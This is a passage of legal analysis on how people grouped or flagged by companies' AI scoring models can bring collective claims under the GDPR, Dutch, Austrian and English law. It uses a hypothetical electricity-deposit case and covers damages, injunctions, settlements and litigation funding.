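The GDPR protects data subjects and the consumer directive protects consumers. Some legal scholars argue that groups made by models fall between the two, and that the AI Act has made the gap more obvious. The Act repeatedly tells companies to consider risks to "groups of persons", but after harm occurs it only lets individuals complain to a regulator and leaves collective claims to the consumer directive. That directive excludes workers, as well as people such as a self-employed plumber buying electricity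 for his workshop. The GDPR can also leave people out. If a supplier used anonymous statistics to withdraw its cheapest tariff from a whole district, the residents would pay more but would not be data subjects, because nobody had processed their data.

The gap is narrower than it appears, because people become data subjects once a company applies a cluster label to them. Workers and the plumber can then give an organisation a mandate under Article 80(1). But they lose the directive's easier route to an injunction and any chance of compensation without signing up. A new rule on who may sue would not be enough for the residents of the district, because the supplier has broken none of their data rights. The scholars who make the argument concede this.

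Several reforms have been proposed. Member states could prefer opt-out actions, including for people who live abroad, and could let trade unions and civil rights organisations sue for people who are not consumers. Courts could sort members into categories by the seriousness of their loss, as Dutch law allows, instead of assessing each person. Lawmakers could amend the AI Act to let organisations represent groups affected by high-risk systems, at least when they seek an order against a practice. Regulators could prioritise complaints from such organisations.

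Letting unions sue looks like the most useful proposal, since a worker can suffer the same injury as a consumer and only the procedure differs. Another proposal is for courts to accept anonymous online support, backed by civil-society organisations, as proof that an organisation speaks for a group, but the Dutch Supreme Court has since made that harder. Wider use of opt-out actions depends on whether EU law permits them in data-protection cases.

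### Whether compensation always needs a mandate

On one reading of the GDPR, an organisation can never claim compensation for people who have not authorised it. Article 80(1), which covers organisations acting with a person's mandate, mentions compensation, but Article 80(2), which covers those acting without one, does not. Recital 142 in the preamble adds that an organisation may not be allowed to claim compensation for someone without that person's mandate.

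The opposite reading, that the GDPR allows opt-out damages claims, has support in the Netherlands, where collective damages claims are opt-out for residents. *Applied country report the Netherlands* (2024) points out that the EU included the GDPR in the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, and that Dutch data-protection law lets people object to being represented, which is in effect an opt-out. The Amsterdam District Court allowed an opt-out claim against TikTok to proceed in 2023, but Freshfields' *Data and tech collective actions and mass claims across Europe* notes that the court did not explicitly address the question and that there is no consensus.

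The wording favours the first reading, that a mandate is still needed. The directive's preamble says that it does not replace the enforcement rules in the laws on its list, so listing the GDPR does not obviously remove the need for a mandate. The best counterargument is that recitals are not binding. The worry behind this recital, that organisations would sue for profit, also matters less where a judge vets the organisation and people can leave the action.

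The District Court of Rotterdam put the question to the Court of Justice on 1 August 2025, in *Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland v Amazon* (C-523/25). NL Times' *Foundation sues Amazon for massive privacy violations; Compensation for every Dutch user* (2023), published while the foundation was preparing the case, reported that it accused Amazon of illegally collecting and selling users' data and wanted compensation for each of about 5 million account holders.

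The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025) lists five questions. The first two are whether the Netherlands may add conditions to those in Article 80(1), in particular that the claims be similar and the organisation representative. The third is whether the organisation needs a track record in data protection. The last two are whether it needs a mandate, and whether it matters that Dutch law gives people up to two chances to opt out, once after the court appoints the representative and once after any settlement.

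The case was still pending in August 2026, when Houthoff described it as decisive for other Dutch claims. If the court rejects the extra conditions, foundations bringing GDPR claims would no longer have to prove that the group supports them. If it requires a mandate, foundations could recover money only for people who sign up. The question about a track record is a particular risk for clusters, because a foundation created for one lawsuit has no track record.

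In October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended its decision on the GDPR claims against TikTok but let the claims on other legal grounds continue, according to CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025). It also disagreed with the lower court's view that non-material damage is too personal for a collective claim, and suggested dividing claimants into subgroups if necessary. It removed a cut-off date that would have excluded people who joined TikTok after November 2022. Removing such a date would help flagged applicants, because the cluster grows for as long as the supplier uses the model.

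### The Privacy Collective v. Oracle and Salesforce

The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, has spent years trying to establish its right to sue. It accuses the software companies Oracle and Salesforce of collecting data on ten million Dutch internet users through cookies and using it to build profiles for advertisers. It claims at least €500 per person from each company, or at least €10 billion in total. The case falls under the WAMCA, the Dutch law on collective damages claims that took effect in January 2020. A judgment under this law binds every resident in the group who does not opt out, so the organisation must be sufficiently representative of them.

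The foundation tried to show support for its case with a button on its website that visitors could click to "like" it. The Amsterdam District Court was not persuaded. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the court found the information about the lawsuit too vague and said nobody could tell whether the people who had clicked were victims. The foundation had also not recorded their contact details, so it could not keep in touch with them.

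In June 2024 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal let the class action against Oracle and Salesforce proceed (Houthoff, *Damages class action against Oracle and Salesforce admissible*, 2024). The court considered support from a "not insignificant" number of people enough. Salesforce challenged this in its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court. Salesforce (2024) describes a foundation that was created for this one claim, would give 10% to 25% of the proceeds to a commercial funder, and tried to make up for its lack of support with likes and aggressive advertising.

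On 17 July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court set the ruling aside. A judge must ask whether "a sufficiently large proportion" of the whole group supports the claim, and "not insignificant" is too low a standard, according to La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The law sets no percentage. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) explains that anonymous likes are not enough unless the court can establish that the people behind them belong to the group.

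Other parts of the ruling help claimants. Support from other organisations counts towards representativeness, and supporters need not be members or actively register. If the people affiliated with an organisation reflect the whole group in a balanced way, a judge can infer that enough of the group supports the claim. Courts must assess representativeness as it stands on the day they decide, so The Privacy Collective can still gather better evidence. The Court of Appeal in The Hague will now reconsider the organisation's representativeness and decide whether the claims for financial loss are similar enough. The question of the mandate can wait until a court examines the merits.

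In May 2026 the foundation filed another action, against the advertising technology company AppLovin, over tracking in free games and other apps. It estimates that the tracking affects at least 8.5 million people in the Netherlands, about 1.5 million of them children, according to an earlier issue of BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026).

### Support from people who do not know they belong

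Anyone who used the internet in the Netherlands could guess that she belonged to The Privacy Collective's group, but members of a cluster that a model inferred often can't tell that they belong to it. A customer whom a model put on a more expensive tariff sees only the price, so she has no reason to support a lawsuit about the model. If she clicks a button to support it anyway, the foundation has to show that the model flagged her. It could ask supporters to obtain their scores through an access request or, in the deposit case, to send a bank statement showing the €1,000 payment.

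That establishes who the supporters are but not what proportion of the group they make up. If a foundation has found 300 people who can prove that they were flagged, they are 10% of a cluster of 3,000, 2.5% of one of 12,000 and 0.5% of one of 60,000. Only the supplier knows the cluster's size. It would be tempted to tell the court that the group is large, because that makes the foundation look unrepresentative, although it would also increase the compensation the supplier might have to pay.

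For the same reason, it is difficult to show that the supporters are a balanced reflection of the group, and volunteers are rarely typical. To check the balance, the foundation needs to know how the supplier's model distributed flags across regions, car types and model versions. It could ask the court for those records early on, but official evaluators of the WAMCA say it is unclear whether a judge may decide such side requests during the initial waiting period.

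A general consumer association may have the best evidence of support. Suppose its members include 40,000 of the supplier's 400,000 applicants. If the model flagged them at the normal rate of 3%, about 1,200 members are in the cluster, a tenth of its total, although neither the association nor those members know which ones they are. Membership is one of the signs of support mentioned when the Dutch parliament passed the law. The supplier could answer that people join an association for its product tests, and that members tend to be better off and so less likely to be flagged. Even so, membership is stronger evidence than a few hundred anonymous likes.

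### How long Dutch admissibility takes

*Five years of WAMCA*, the official evaluation by Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues (2025), covered 95 collective actions from January 2020 to April 2025. Courts had not fixed collective damages in any of them. First-instance judges took 554 days on average to decide admissibility, according to BEUC's account of the evaluation. That is about a year and a half before a judge considers whether the company did anything wrong, and appeals can make the wait much longer, as in The Privacy Collective's case.

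A long wait is especially damaging when the evidence is a scoring log that the company may delete within a year, so a foundation should ask the company at the start to keep the log.

Separate admissibility stages also slow cases elsewhere. In February 2026, a Slovenian consumer organisation reported that a court had dismissed its action against a bank at the admissibility stage, almost four years after it filed. By BEUC's count, eleven member states have such a stage and about as many do not.

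In the Netherlands, an organisation that pursues a non-commercial aim and claims no damages faces a lighter test, and Loyens & Loeff's *5 Years Of Dutch Class Actions Under The WAMCA* (2025) reports that such cases progress much more quickly. The firm thinks the delays in damages cases will shrink as higher courts settle the open questions. That is plausible for arguments about an organisation's governance, which keep recurring, but a dispute over its support within a cluster would depend on the facts of each case.

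### noyb's two actions against CRIF

Austrian law allows collective damages claims only for people who opt in, so noyb has divided its case against the credit agency CRIF in two. In June 2026 it filed an injunction action as a state-approved qualified entity, asking a court to stop the practice for everyone in future. noyb argues that CRIF obtained addresses from companies that may sell them only for marketing, failed to tell people it was listing them, and had no legal basis for recording almost every adult in the country. CRIF argues that it has a legitimate interest in having the database. The filing also suspended the time limits on consumers' own claims.

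The damages action will be separate, and each person has to register for it. noyb expects about €500 for each person whom CRIF unlawfully listed or scored. It pays the costs of the case and will deduct a €39 fee from the compensation only if it wins.

This definition covers almost everyone, so nobody has to prove they received a low score. It avoids the difficulty of describing a cluster, but someone with an excellent score would receive as much as someone a phone company turned away. The cost to CRIF will depend more on how many people hear about the case than on how many it scored. The claim would be worth about €1.2 million if only the 2,440 people in noyb's earlier data project registered, and €500 million if a million people did.

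noyb has since received help from cases it did not bring. In noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), published on 1 September, it reported several rulings by the Austrian Supreme Court in lawsuits run by a Viennese lawyer, Robert Haupt. The court held that a credit agency may not collect personal data from an address publisher that processes them for marketing, because the GDPR restricts the use of data to the purpose for which a company collected them.

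These rulings confirm one of noyb's main allegations before its own case has had a first hearing, and a lower court is unlikely to depart from them. noyb's headline claim that the way is clear for the class action goes too far, because the rulings concern where the data came from. CRIF can still dispute whether scoring people on other data is unlawful and whether each participant suffered damage. According to BEUC, Austria has no separate admissibility stage, but noyb expects the admissibility of the damages action to go through several courts before any court examines the claims.

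### England after Lloyd and Prismall

The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. The UK's version of the GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to act for them, but in 2021 the government decided not to let organisations sue for data subjects without that authorisation. Claimants have therefore tried an older rule of English procedure, which lets one person sue for everyone who has the "same interest" in a claim. The others do not have to sign up or even know about the case, so the rule seems well suited to a group that a model has inferred.

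In Lloyd v. Google, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd brought a representative action on behalf of about four million iPhone users. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by bypassing the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. To give everyone the same interest, he claimed a uniform sum for loss of control over their data, without examining what Google had learned about any of them. At the £750 each he suggested, damages would have totalled £3 billion.

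The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim against Google in November 2021. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, a claimant had to show financial loss or distress, and the breach alone did not count as damage. A court would also have needed to know how far Google had tracked each person. The judgment still allowed a representative to ask for a declaration that a company had broken the law, after which members could claim damages individually. The representative could also claim damages for the whole group if everyone's loss was the same, for example because the company had wrongly charged them all a fixed fee.

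The claim in Prismall v. Google was for a different legal wrong, the misuse of private information, which does not require proof of loss or distress. Andrew Prismall represented about 1.6 million people whose medical records a London hospital trust had passed to Google's AI company DeepMind for an app that detects kidney injury. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. A representative can rely only on what is true of every member, so the judges had to test the claim on the person with the weakest case, such as a patient whose file held very little or who had spoken publicly about her treatment. They found that such a person had no realistic prospect of winning. In a claim about profiling, the weakest member might be someone whose profile contained only her type of car.

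English claimants can still sue together if they sign up. In Farley v. Paymaster, more than 400 current and former Sussex police officers joined a single claim form after a pension administrator sent statements to out-of-date addresses. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025 rethinking thresholds in privacy class actions* (2026) treats the case as part of a trend towards recognising a broader range of privacy claims. The officers were easier to bring together than applicants flagged by an AI model would be, because they belonged to the same pension scheme.

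Opt-out claims for damages are available in competition law. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta lost an appeal to block one such claim, over the use of millions of Facebook users' data. The claimants must show that a company broke competition law, for instance by abusing a dominant position, which an electricity supplier with several strong competitors would not have. They cannot simply relabel another breach as a competition breach. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal blocked an £800 million claim against six water companies because, as BEUC explains, it depended on reporting duties that only the regulator may enforce.

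### The deposit claim in three countries

In the Netherlands, a foundation could sue on behalf of "every resident whom the supplier asked for a €1,000 deposit because of a score". People know whether they paid, so the foundation can advertise for supporters and check their bank statements. Before suing, it must invite the supplier to negotiate. It must then enter its claim in a public register and wait at least three months so that other organisations can file competing claims. If the foundation passes the admissibility test, the court appoints it as exclusive representative, defines the group and lets people opt out. The parties must then attempt a settlement before the court examines the supplier's conduct. If the foundation wins, the court can set compensation by category, with one amount for people who used savings to pay the deposit and another for those who borrowed.

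At €80 each, the 12,000 members would receive €960,000. A funder taking 10% to 25%, the range Salesforce attributes to The Privacy Collective's funder, would get €96,000 to €240,000 after several years of litigation. The Dutch evaluation found that only cases with high potential returns are likely to attract funding, so the foundation would probably need to add a claim for non-material damage or rely on donations.

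If the Court of Justice requires a mandate, the claim would shrink to €48,000 even if 600 people signed up, an optimistic 5%. The foundation could try to avoid this by arguing that the deposit was an unfair contract term, since consumer law does not require a data-protection mandate. It could also drop the claim for money and seek only an order against the use of addresses, under the lighter admissibility test. But judges disagree about whether that test is available when the order could support later damages claims.

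In Austria, a qualified entity could seek an injunction on behalf of all present and future applicants without finding any supporters. A damages action needs claims from at least 50 consumers. Only 18 of the 12,000 flagged applicants would come forward if they joined at the rate in the Workday age case, which was about one in 670 on a low estimate of those eligible. The real number should be higher because people remember paying €1,000, but a €39 fee like noyb's would take almost half of each person's €80.

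The entity would do better to recruit after winning the injunction, when the court can order the supplier to write to everyone concerned. A member who receives the letter learns that a model flagged her and that a court has found the practice unlawful. Time limits are suspended during the injunction case, so she should still be able to claim. But the supplier can delay the letter for years by appealing.

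In England, one flagged applicant would have to volunteer as the representative. Her case fits the "same interest" rule better than Lloyd's or Prismall's, because every member lost the use of the same sum for the same two years. A court could calculate that loss at a single rate of interest, much as it would refund a fixed fee. Members who paid more than that rate to borrow the money would have to accept the standard amount or bring their own claims.

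The volunteer would still need to show that the supplier committed the same breach against every member. A 2025 Act relaxed the British rules on automated decisions, so she would probably have to argue that the supplier left out a required safeguard, such as telling applicants about the decision and letting them ask for a human review. If she lost, she would normally have to pay much of the supplier's legal costs, and she would be taking that risk for the equivalent of €80.

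## Measuring the loss and choosing a remedy

Two years' interest at 4% came to €80 for each flagged applicant. That is €960,000 for the whole cluster, or €48,000 if only 5% of its members sign up.

The claim shrinks further if some members would have paid the extra interest under a lawful model too. Suppose the expert reruns the model without addresses and 4,800 members, or 40%, are still above the cut-off. The unlawful use of addresses cost those people no extra interest, so the loss falls to 7,200 × €80 = €576,000. If only 5% of the remaining 7,200 have signed up, the claim is worth about €28,800, which would hardly cover the expert's fee.

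### When nobody can say who would have escaped

The rerun gives a definite answer only if there is one obvious lawful model. If the supplier could have built several, the expert may only be able to say that an applicant would have avoided the deposit under, for example, 60% of them. Where claimants must show that the breach more probably than not caused their loss, a 60% chance entitles each of them to the full €80, and the supplier pays €960,000, while a 40% chance entitles them to nothing.

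Some courts will compensate the lost chance itself. In Chaplin v. Hicks (1911), the English Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 to a woman who had missed the final of a beauty contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes. Under this approach, each flagged applicant would receive 60% of €80, or €48, and the total would again be €576,000. This suits a cluster well because the total damages match the harm the supplier probably did, even though nobody knows exactly whom it harmed.

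Lost chances are worth more to people whom a model turned away. The figures in the Workday case imply about one offer for every 13 applications. If a tool wrongly screened out someone with average prospects, and the job was worth €20,000 more to her than what she did instead, she lost a chance worth about €1,500. But applicants differ in their prospects and in how much the job is worth to them, so a group's loss is much harder to calculate than it is for the deposit.

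### Distress and loss of control

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for non-material damage as well as financial loss. In the leading case on this, Österreichische Post, an Austrian address broker, had used an algorithm from 2017 to group people by political leaning, which it inferred from social and demographic data. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company had not shared this inference, but he had not consented to it, and he felt offended and exposed. He sued for €1,000 and an order to stop the processing. The Austrian courts granted the order but refused the money, because national law compensated such feelings only above a certain level of seriousness.

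In *Österreichische Post* (CJEU, 2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants can be compensated only if they show a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. National law cannot require the damage to be serious. National rules determine the amount of compensation, as long as they do not make it excessively difficult to claim.

The court gave more detail in *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (CJEU, 2025), which concerned a bank employee who mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that he feels it because of the breach. Compensation under Article 82 has no punitive purpose, so a judge may not award more because the company broke the law deliberately. Slight harm can justify a small sum, and where national law allows it, an apology can be enough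 if it makes up for the harm in full. The electricity supplier might therefore offer 12,000 letters of apology for the distress, but these would not replace the lost interest.

A March 2026 ruling, *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (CJEU, 2026), is closer to the situation of people who do not know what a model has recorded about them. A man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later for the data it held on him, and demanded €1,000 when it refused. The court held that a wrongful refusal can give rise to compensation, and that uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data can count as damage if the person actually suffered it. That would help an applicant whose supplier will not tell her whether it scored her. However, someone who hands over data to manufacture a claim gets no compensation, and a company may refuse even a first request if it can show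 that intention. This poses little risk to people who applied because they needed electricity, but a campaign urging them to request their scores mainly to collect money would be riskier.

National courts still disagree about whether loss of control is damage in itself (Allnutt and Becker, *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, 2026). In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that it is, and indicated that around €100 could be appropriate. The Regional Court of Erfurt has since asked the EU Court of Justice for clarification in C-273/25 (Clyde & Co, *GDPR damage claims*, 2025). Clyde & Co's later note, *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), criticises the Federal Court for keeping to its claimant-friendly position in a data-leak case without waiting for the answer.

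### Sixteen Dutch actions and €80 billion

Collective claims for non-material damage have so far been very large. According to BEUC, a 2026 study called *€80 Billion in claims, but no damage?* examined the 16 collective GDPR actions brought in the Netherlands from 2020 to July 2026 and put their combined value at more than €80 billion, an average of €5 billion each. The study highlights how difficult it is to establish damage for a whole group, particularly when the claim rests on loss of control, an invasion of privacy or fear of future misuse.

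The European rulings help to explain the difficulty because they require damage beyond the breach itself. A company may have committed the same breach against everyone, but people react differently. One internet user may be upset to learn that an advertiser has profiled her, while another may not mind. Claims for a flat sum per person, such as the €500 that The Privacy Collective wants for each of ten million internet users, avoid the question of what any of them suffered.

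Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers, in *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR*, propose treating *opacity loss* as a kind of damage that does not depend on feelings. The idea comes from the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, and it refers to the harm people suffer when a company can guess more accurately about them. What the company learns about one person also improves its guesses about others like her, so the harm is collective by nature. In a post on Transformative Private Law, the same scholars respond to some critics who think such claims would use private law to punish companies. They answer that the damages would compensate real harm and that any deterrence would be a by-product.

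Opacity loss fits profiling well, but it would be hard to apply to the deposit. Suppose that 2% of all applicants default. When the model raises its estimate for a flagged applicant from 2% to 5%, she becomes less opaque to the supplier. So does an unflagged applicant whose estimate drops to 1.9%, although that spares him a deposit. A court would have to explain why the supplier's knowledge harmed him, or compensate only the people it was used against. The supplier could also argue that opacity loss is just another name for the unlawful processing, which by itself gives no right to compensation.

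### What €500 each would add

| | All 12,000 members | 600 who sign up |
|---|---|---|
| Lost interest | €960,000 | €48,000 |
| Lost interest, if 40% would have paid anyway | €576,000 | €28,800 |
| €500 each for non-material damage | €6,000,000 | €300,000 |
| Lost interest for all, plus €500 each | €6,960,000 | €348,000 |

The flat sum makes the claim more than seven times as large. The argument that 40% would have paid anyway would not reduce it, because the supplier processed those people's addresses unlawfully too. At the German figure of €100, the flat sum would add €1.2 million to the claim.

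But the supplier processed the addresses of all 400,000 applicants. If that alone justified €500 each, the supplier would owe €200 million, and membership of the cluster would make no difference. A more defensible claim would seek the €500 for being marked by a machine as a likely bad payer and having to pay a €1,000 deposit as a result. Judges could more readily believe that this upset the claimants, though distress would still be hard to prove for someone who assumed that every customer paid a deposit.

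### Paying people who lost different amounts

Interest losses vary too. Suppose that 9,000 members took the €1,000 from savings and lost €80 each, while 3,000 borrowed it at 15% and lost €300 each. The total is €1.62 million, or €135 per person on average. Paying everyone the average would give savers €55 too much and borrowers €165 too little.

Dutch law instead allows a court to set a separate sum for each subgroup, and Dutch judges seem willing to work with such differences. According to BEUC, the Amsterdam District Court in July 2026 admitted a claim against the banks ING and bunq for about 700 victims of an alleged gold investment fraud, although they had lost different amounts. In the deposit case, a borrower would send in her loan statement, and everyone else would get €80 automatically. Someone who had borrowed from her sister might be unable to prove the loan.

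Legislators can remove the need to prove loss by fixing an amount in advance. The American credit reporting statute sets damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a company would owe a class of 12,000 between $1.2 million and $12 million. Such sums make small claims worth bringing, but they can far exceed the harm. In the EU, a fixed payment for every breach would conflict with Article 82's requirement that the claimant suffered damage. A standard tariff for people who have proved some damage would be easier to defend.

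*Sampling* estimates the total from a few members. If 100 of 400 randomly chosen members had borrowed, the share of borrowers in the whole cluster would probably lie between 21% and 29%, and the total loss between €1.51 million and €1.73 million. In Tyson Foods, the US Supreme Court accepted a sample of how long meat-plant workers took to put on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same evidence in an individual case. An electricity customer could not, because showing that a quarter of other customers took out a loan would not prove that she did. Even if a court accepts the estimate, it still has to identify the borrowers before it can pay them. Sampling is therefore most useful for checking a proposed settlement, while individual payments depend on the supplier's accounts and members' own statements.

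### Orders against the model

None of these payments protects next year's applicants. A court ordered Österreichische Post to stop processing the data on the man's supposed politics, and Austria's Supreme Court upheld the order in April 2021, while his claim for money was still undecided. A similar order could forbid the supplier to use addresses, without anyone having to measure a loss.

Under the Quirin ruling, the GDPR itself does not entitle a person who has not asked for erasure to an order against future breaches, but member states may provide for one. A judge may not reduce or replace compensation because the claimant has also won such an order, so flagged applicants can ask for both.

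If the supplier only stops using addresses, the old flags stay in place, so claimants may also want it to rescore people. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did something comparable when it ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate wrongly deactivated drivers, as Episcopo and colleagues report. The supplier would then return the deposits of the 7,200 people who fall below the cut-off. Someone six months into the two years would save €60. People who already have their deposits back would gain nothing, but a household that was refused a contract might get one.

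An order to delete the model may achieve little unless it also bans the company from using a replacement. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission required the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using such surveillance for five years. Without a similar ban, the electricity supplier could train a nearly identical model from the same customer records within days. The flagged applicants may also have no right of their own to demand deletion of the model, since the supplier trained it on earlier customers. They can ask the supplier to erase their scores, but those are their best evidence. While the claim is pending, they should ask it to keep the scores but stop using them, as Article 18 of the GDPR allows.

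Outside audits work better for a model that keeps changing. Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements included one. Meta had to build a system that brought the audience who saw an advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. The parties later agreed that the two audiences should differ by no more than 10% by sex for about nine in ten housing advertisements, and by no more than 10% by estimated race for about eight in ten. An outside reviewer checked the results, and the court kept oversight until June 2026. SafeRent's settlement also provided for outside validation of any new score for voucher holders.

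An auditor could test each new version of the deposit model for features that stand in for the address. If the cluster has no link with a protected group, there is no obvious gap between groups to measure, so the order would have to state what the auditor should look for. For instance, it could cap the ratio of total deposits to unpaid bills at a level below the current 20 to 1.

### Conflicts inside the group and outside it

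Members may disagree about how to share a payment. If the supplier offers €576,000, the 7,200 people who would not have had to pay the deposit want €80 each. The other 4,800 would rather divide it equally among all 12,000, at €48 each. Separate representatives for the two subgroups would make the disagreement visible to the judge. The supplier may also offer to change its model in exchange for a smaller payment, which could help future customers, but people who have already paid may never benefit.

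Dissolving the cluster can also shift the cost to people outside the case. If the supplier stops using addresses but still demands deposits from 12,000 applicants, 4,800 of them will come from the old group and 7,200 will be people who would not have owed a deposit under the first model. If it abolishes deposits, it loses €960,000 in interest and absorbs €600,000 in unpaid bills. Spread over all 400,000 customers, the total is €3.90 each. Most people would probably accept paying €3.90 to spare 12,000 others an €80 loss.

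The effect can be larger in insurance, where the differences in risk are greater. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Young women, who had typically paid less for car insurance than young men, lost that advantage from December 2012. People outside the cluster normally have no say in such a case, so a judge deciding on an injunction should ask what the supplier will do instead.

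### Checking a settlement

Most of these conflicts are likely to surface when the parties settle. The Representative Actions Directive requires a court or an administrative authority to approve settlements over redress, but lets member states decide whether that body may reject a settlement as unfair and whether individual consumers may refuse to be bound. Of the 26 national laws BEUC compared, about a third, including those of the Netherlands, Belgium and Poland, have both safeguards. Another third, including those of Sweden and Denmark, allow only the fairness review. Germany lets registered consumers withdraw within a month but does not expressly let the judge reject a settlement as unfair. Austria and Italy appear to have neither safeguard.

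A right to withdraw does little for someone who does not know that a model flagged her, so a review of fairness matters more to a cluster. The judge should ask for the number of flagged people and an estimate of their losses. With those figures, the judge can see that an offer of €200,000 in vouchers is far below a loss of €576,000 or more. Large groups can still receive worthwhile sums. BEUC also reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay American iPhone buyers $250 million, at $25 to $95 each, over the advertising of its AI features.

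Settlements sometimes give unclaimed money to a charity, an arrangement lawyers call *cy-près*. This can make sense when nobody can find the members. The electricity supplier has its customers' accounts, so a judge could require it to credit the members directly, without a claim form. Robodebt's victims likewise got refunds from a government that already knew whom it had charged.

### Who pays for the case

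Someone has to pay lawyers and experts for years before any of this money arrives. Alexander Morell and Daniel Schellenberg argue in a May 2026 paper on the incentives of litigation finance that outside funding is essential, since scattered victims cannot organise to share the cost. A funder pays the costs and takes part of the proceeds if the case succeeds. According to Freshfields, funders in the Netherlands sometimes take as much as 25% of the claim's value.

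At that rate, adding €500 per member for distress would raise the funder's earnings from €240,000 to €1.74 million. The funder therefore has a reason to favour the distress claim, which is harder to prove, and perhaps to prefer a quick settlement to an audit that earns it nothing. One response is to restrict funders, as a bill before the New Jersey legislature would do by capping their share at 25% and forbidding them to influence settlement decisions.

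C-431/26 is one of two pending cases at the Court of Justice that could change litigation funding in Europe. It concerns Ius Omnibus, a Portuguese consumer association that sued 12 banks over a cartel in 2024 with money from the funder Augusta Ventures. According to BEUC, the funder cannot interfere in the case and will receive whatever the Portuguese court considers "reasonable and equitable". The Portuguese court asks whether the association is still independent if the funder also pays its board members. Comte (2026) notes in *Litigation funding faces first review at EU's top court* that the industry has so far escaped EU regulation and that the ruling may affect plans to revisit the legislation on class actions. Although this is a competition case, a strict view of independence would also worry foundations created to bring a single data claim.

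C-323/26 concerns a different form of collective redress, in which a company takes over people's claims and sues in its own name. Protectra, a German debt-collection agency, pooled the claims of more than 50 customers after a cyberattack, according to MLex's *Profit-making model for mass GDPR claims lands at EU's top court* (2026). The regional court in Leipzig has asked whether Article 80(1) of the GDPR, on mandates for non-profit organisations, prohibits this (Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius, 2026). If it does not, a company could gather the claims of flagged applicants without meeting the conditions for a representative organisation.

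The company would still have to find those applicants, and it could not obtain their scores itself. In February 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a Swiss company that had bought claims against a private health insurer and then demanded the customers' data. Heuking's *BGH Limits the Use of Article 15 GDPR in Claims Purchases* (2026) explains that the right of access had not passed to the buyer with the claims. A flagged applicant would therefore benefit from requesting her score before selling her claim.
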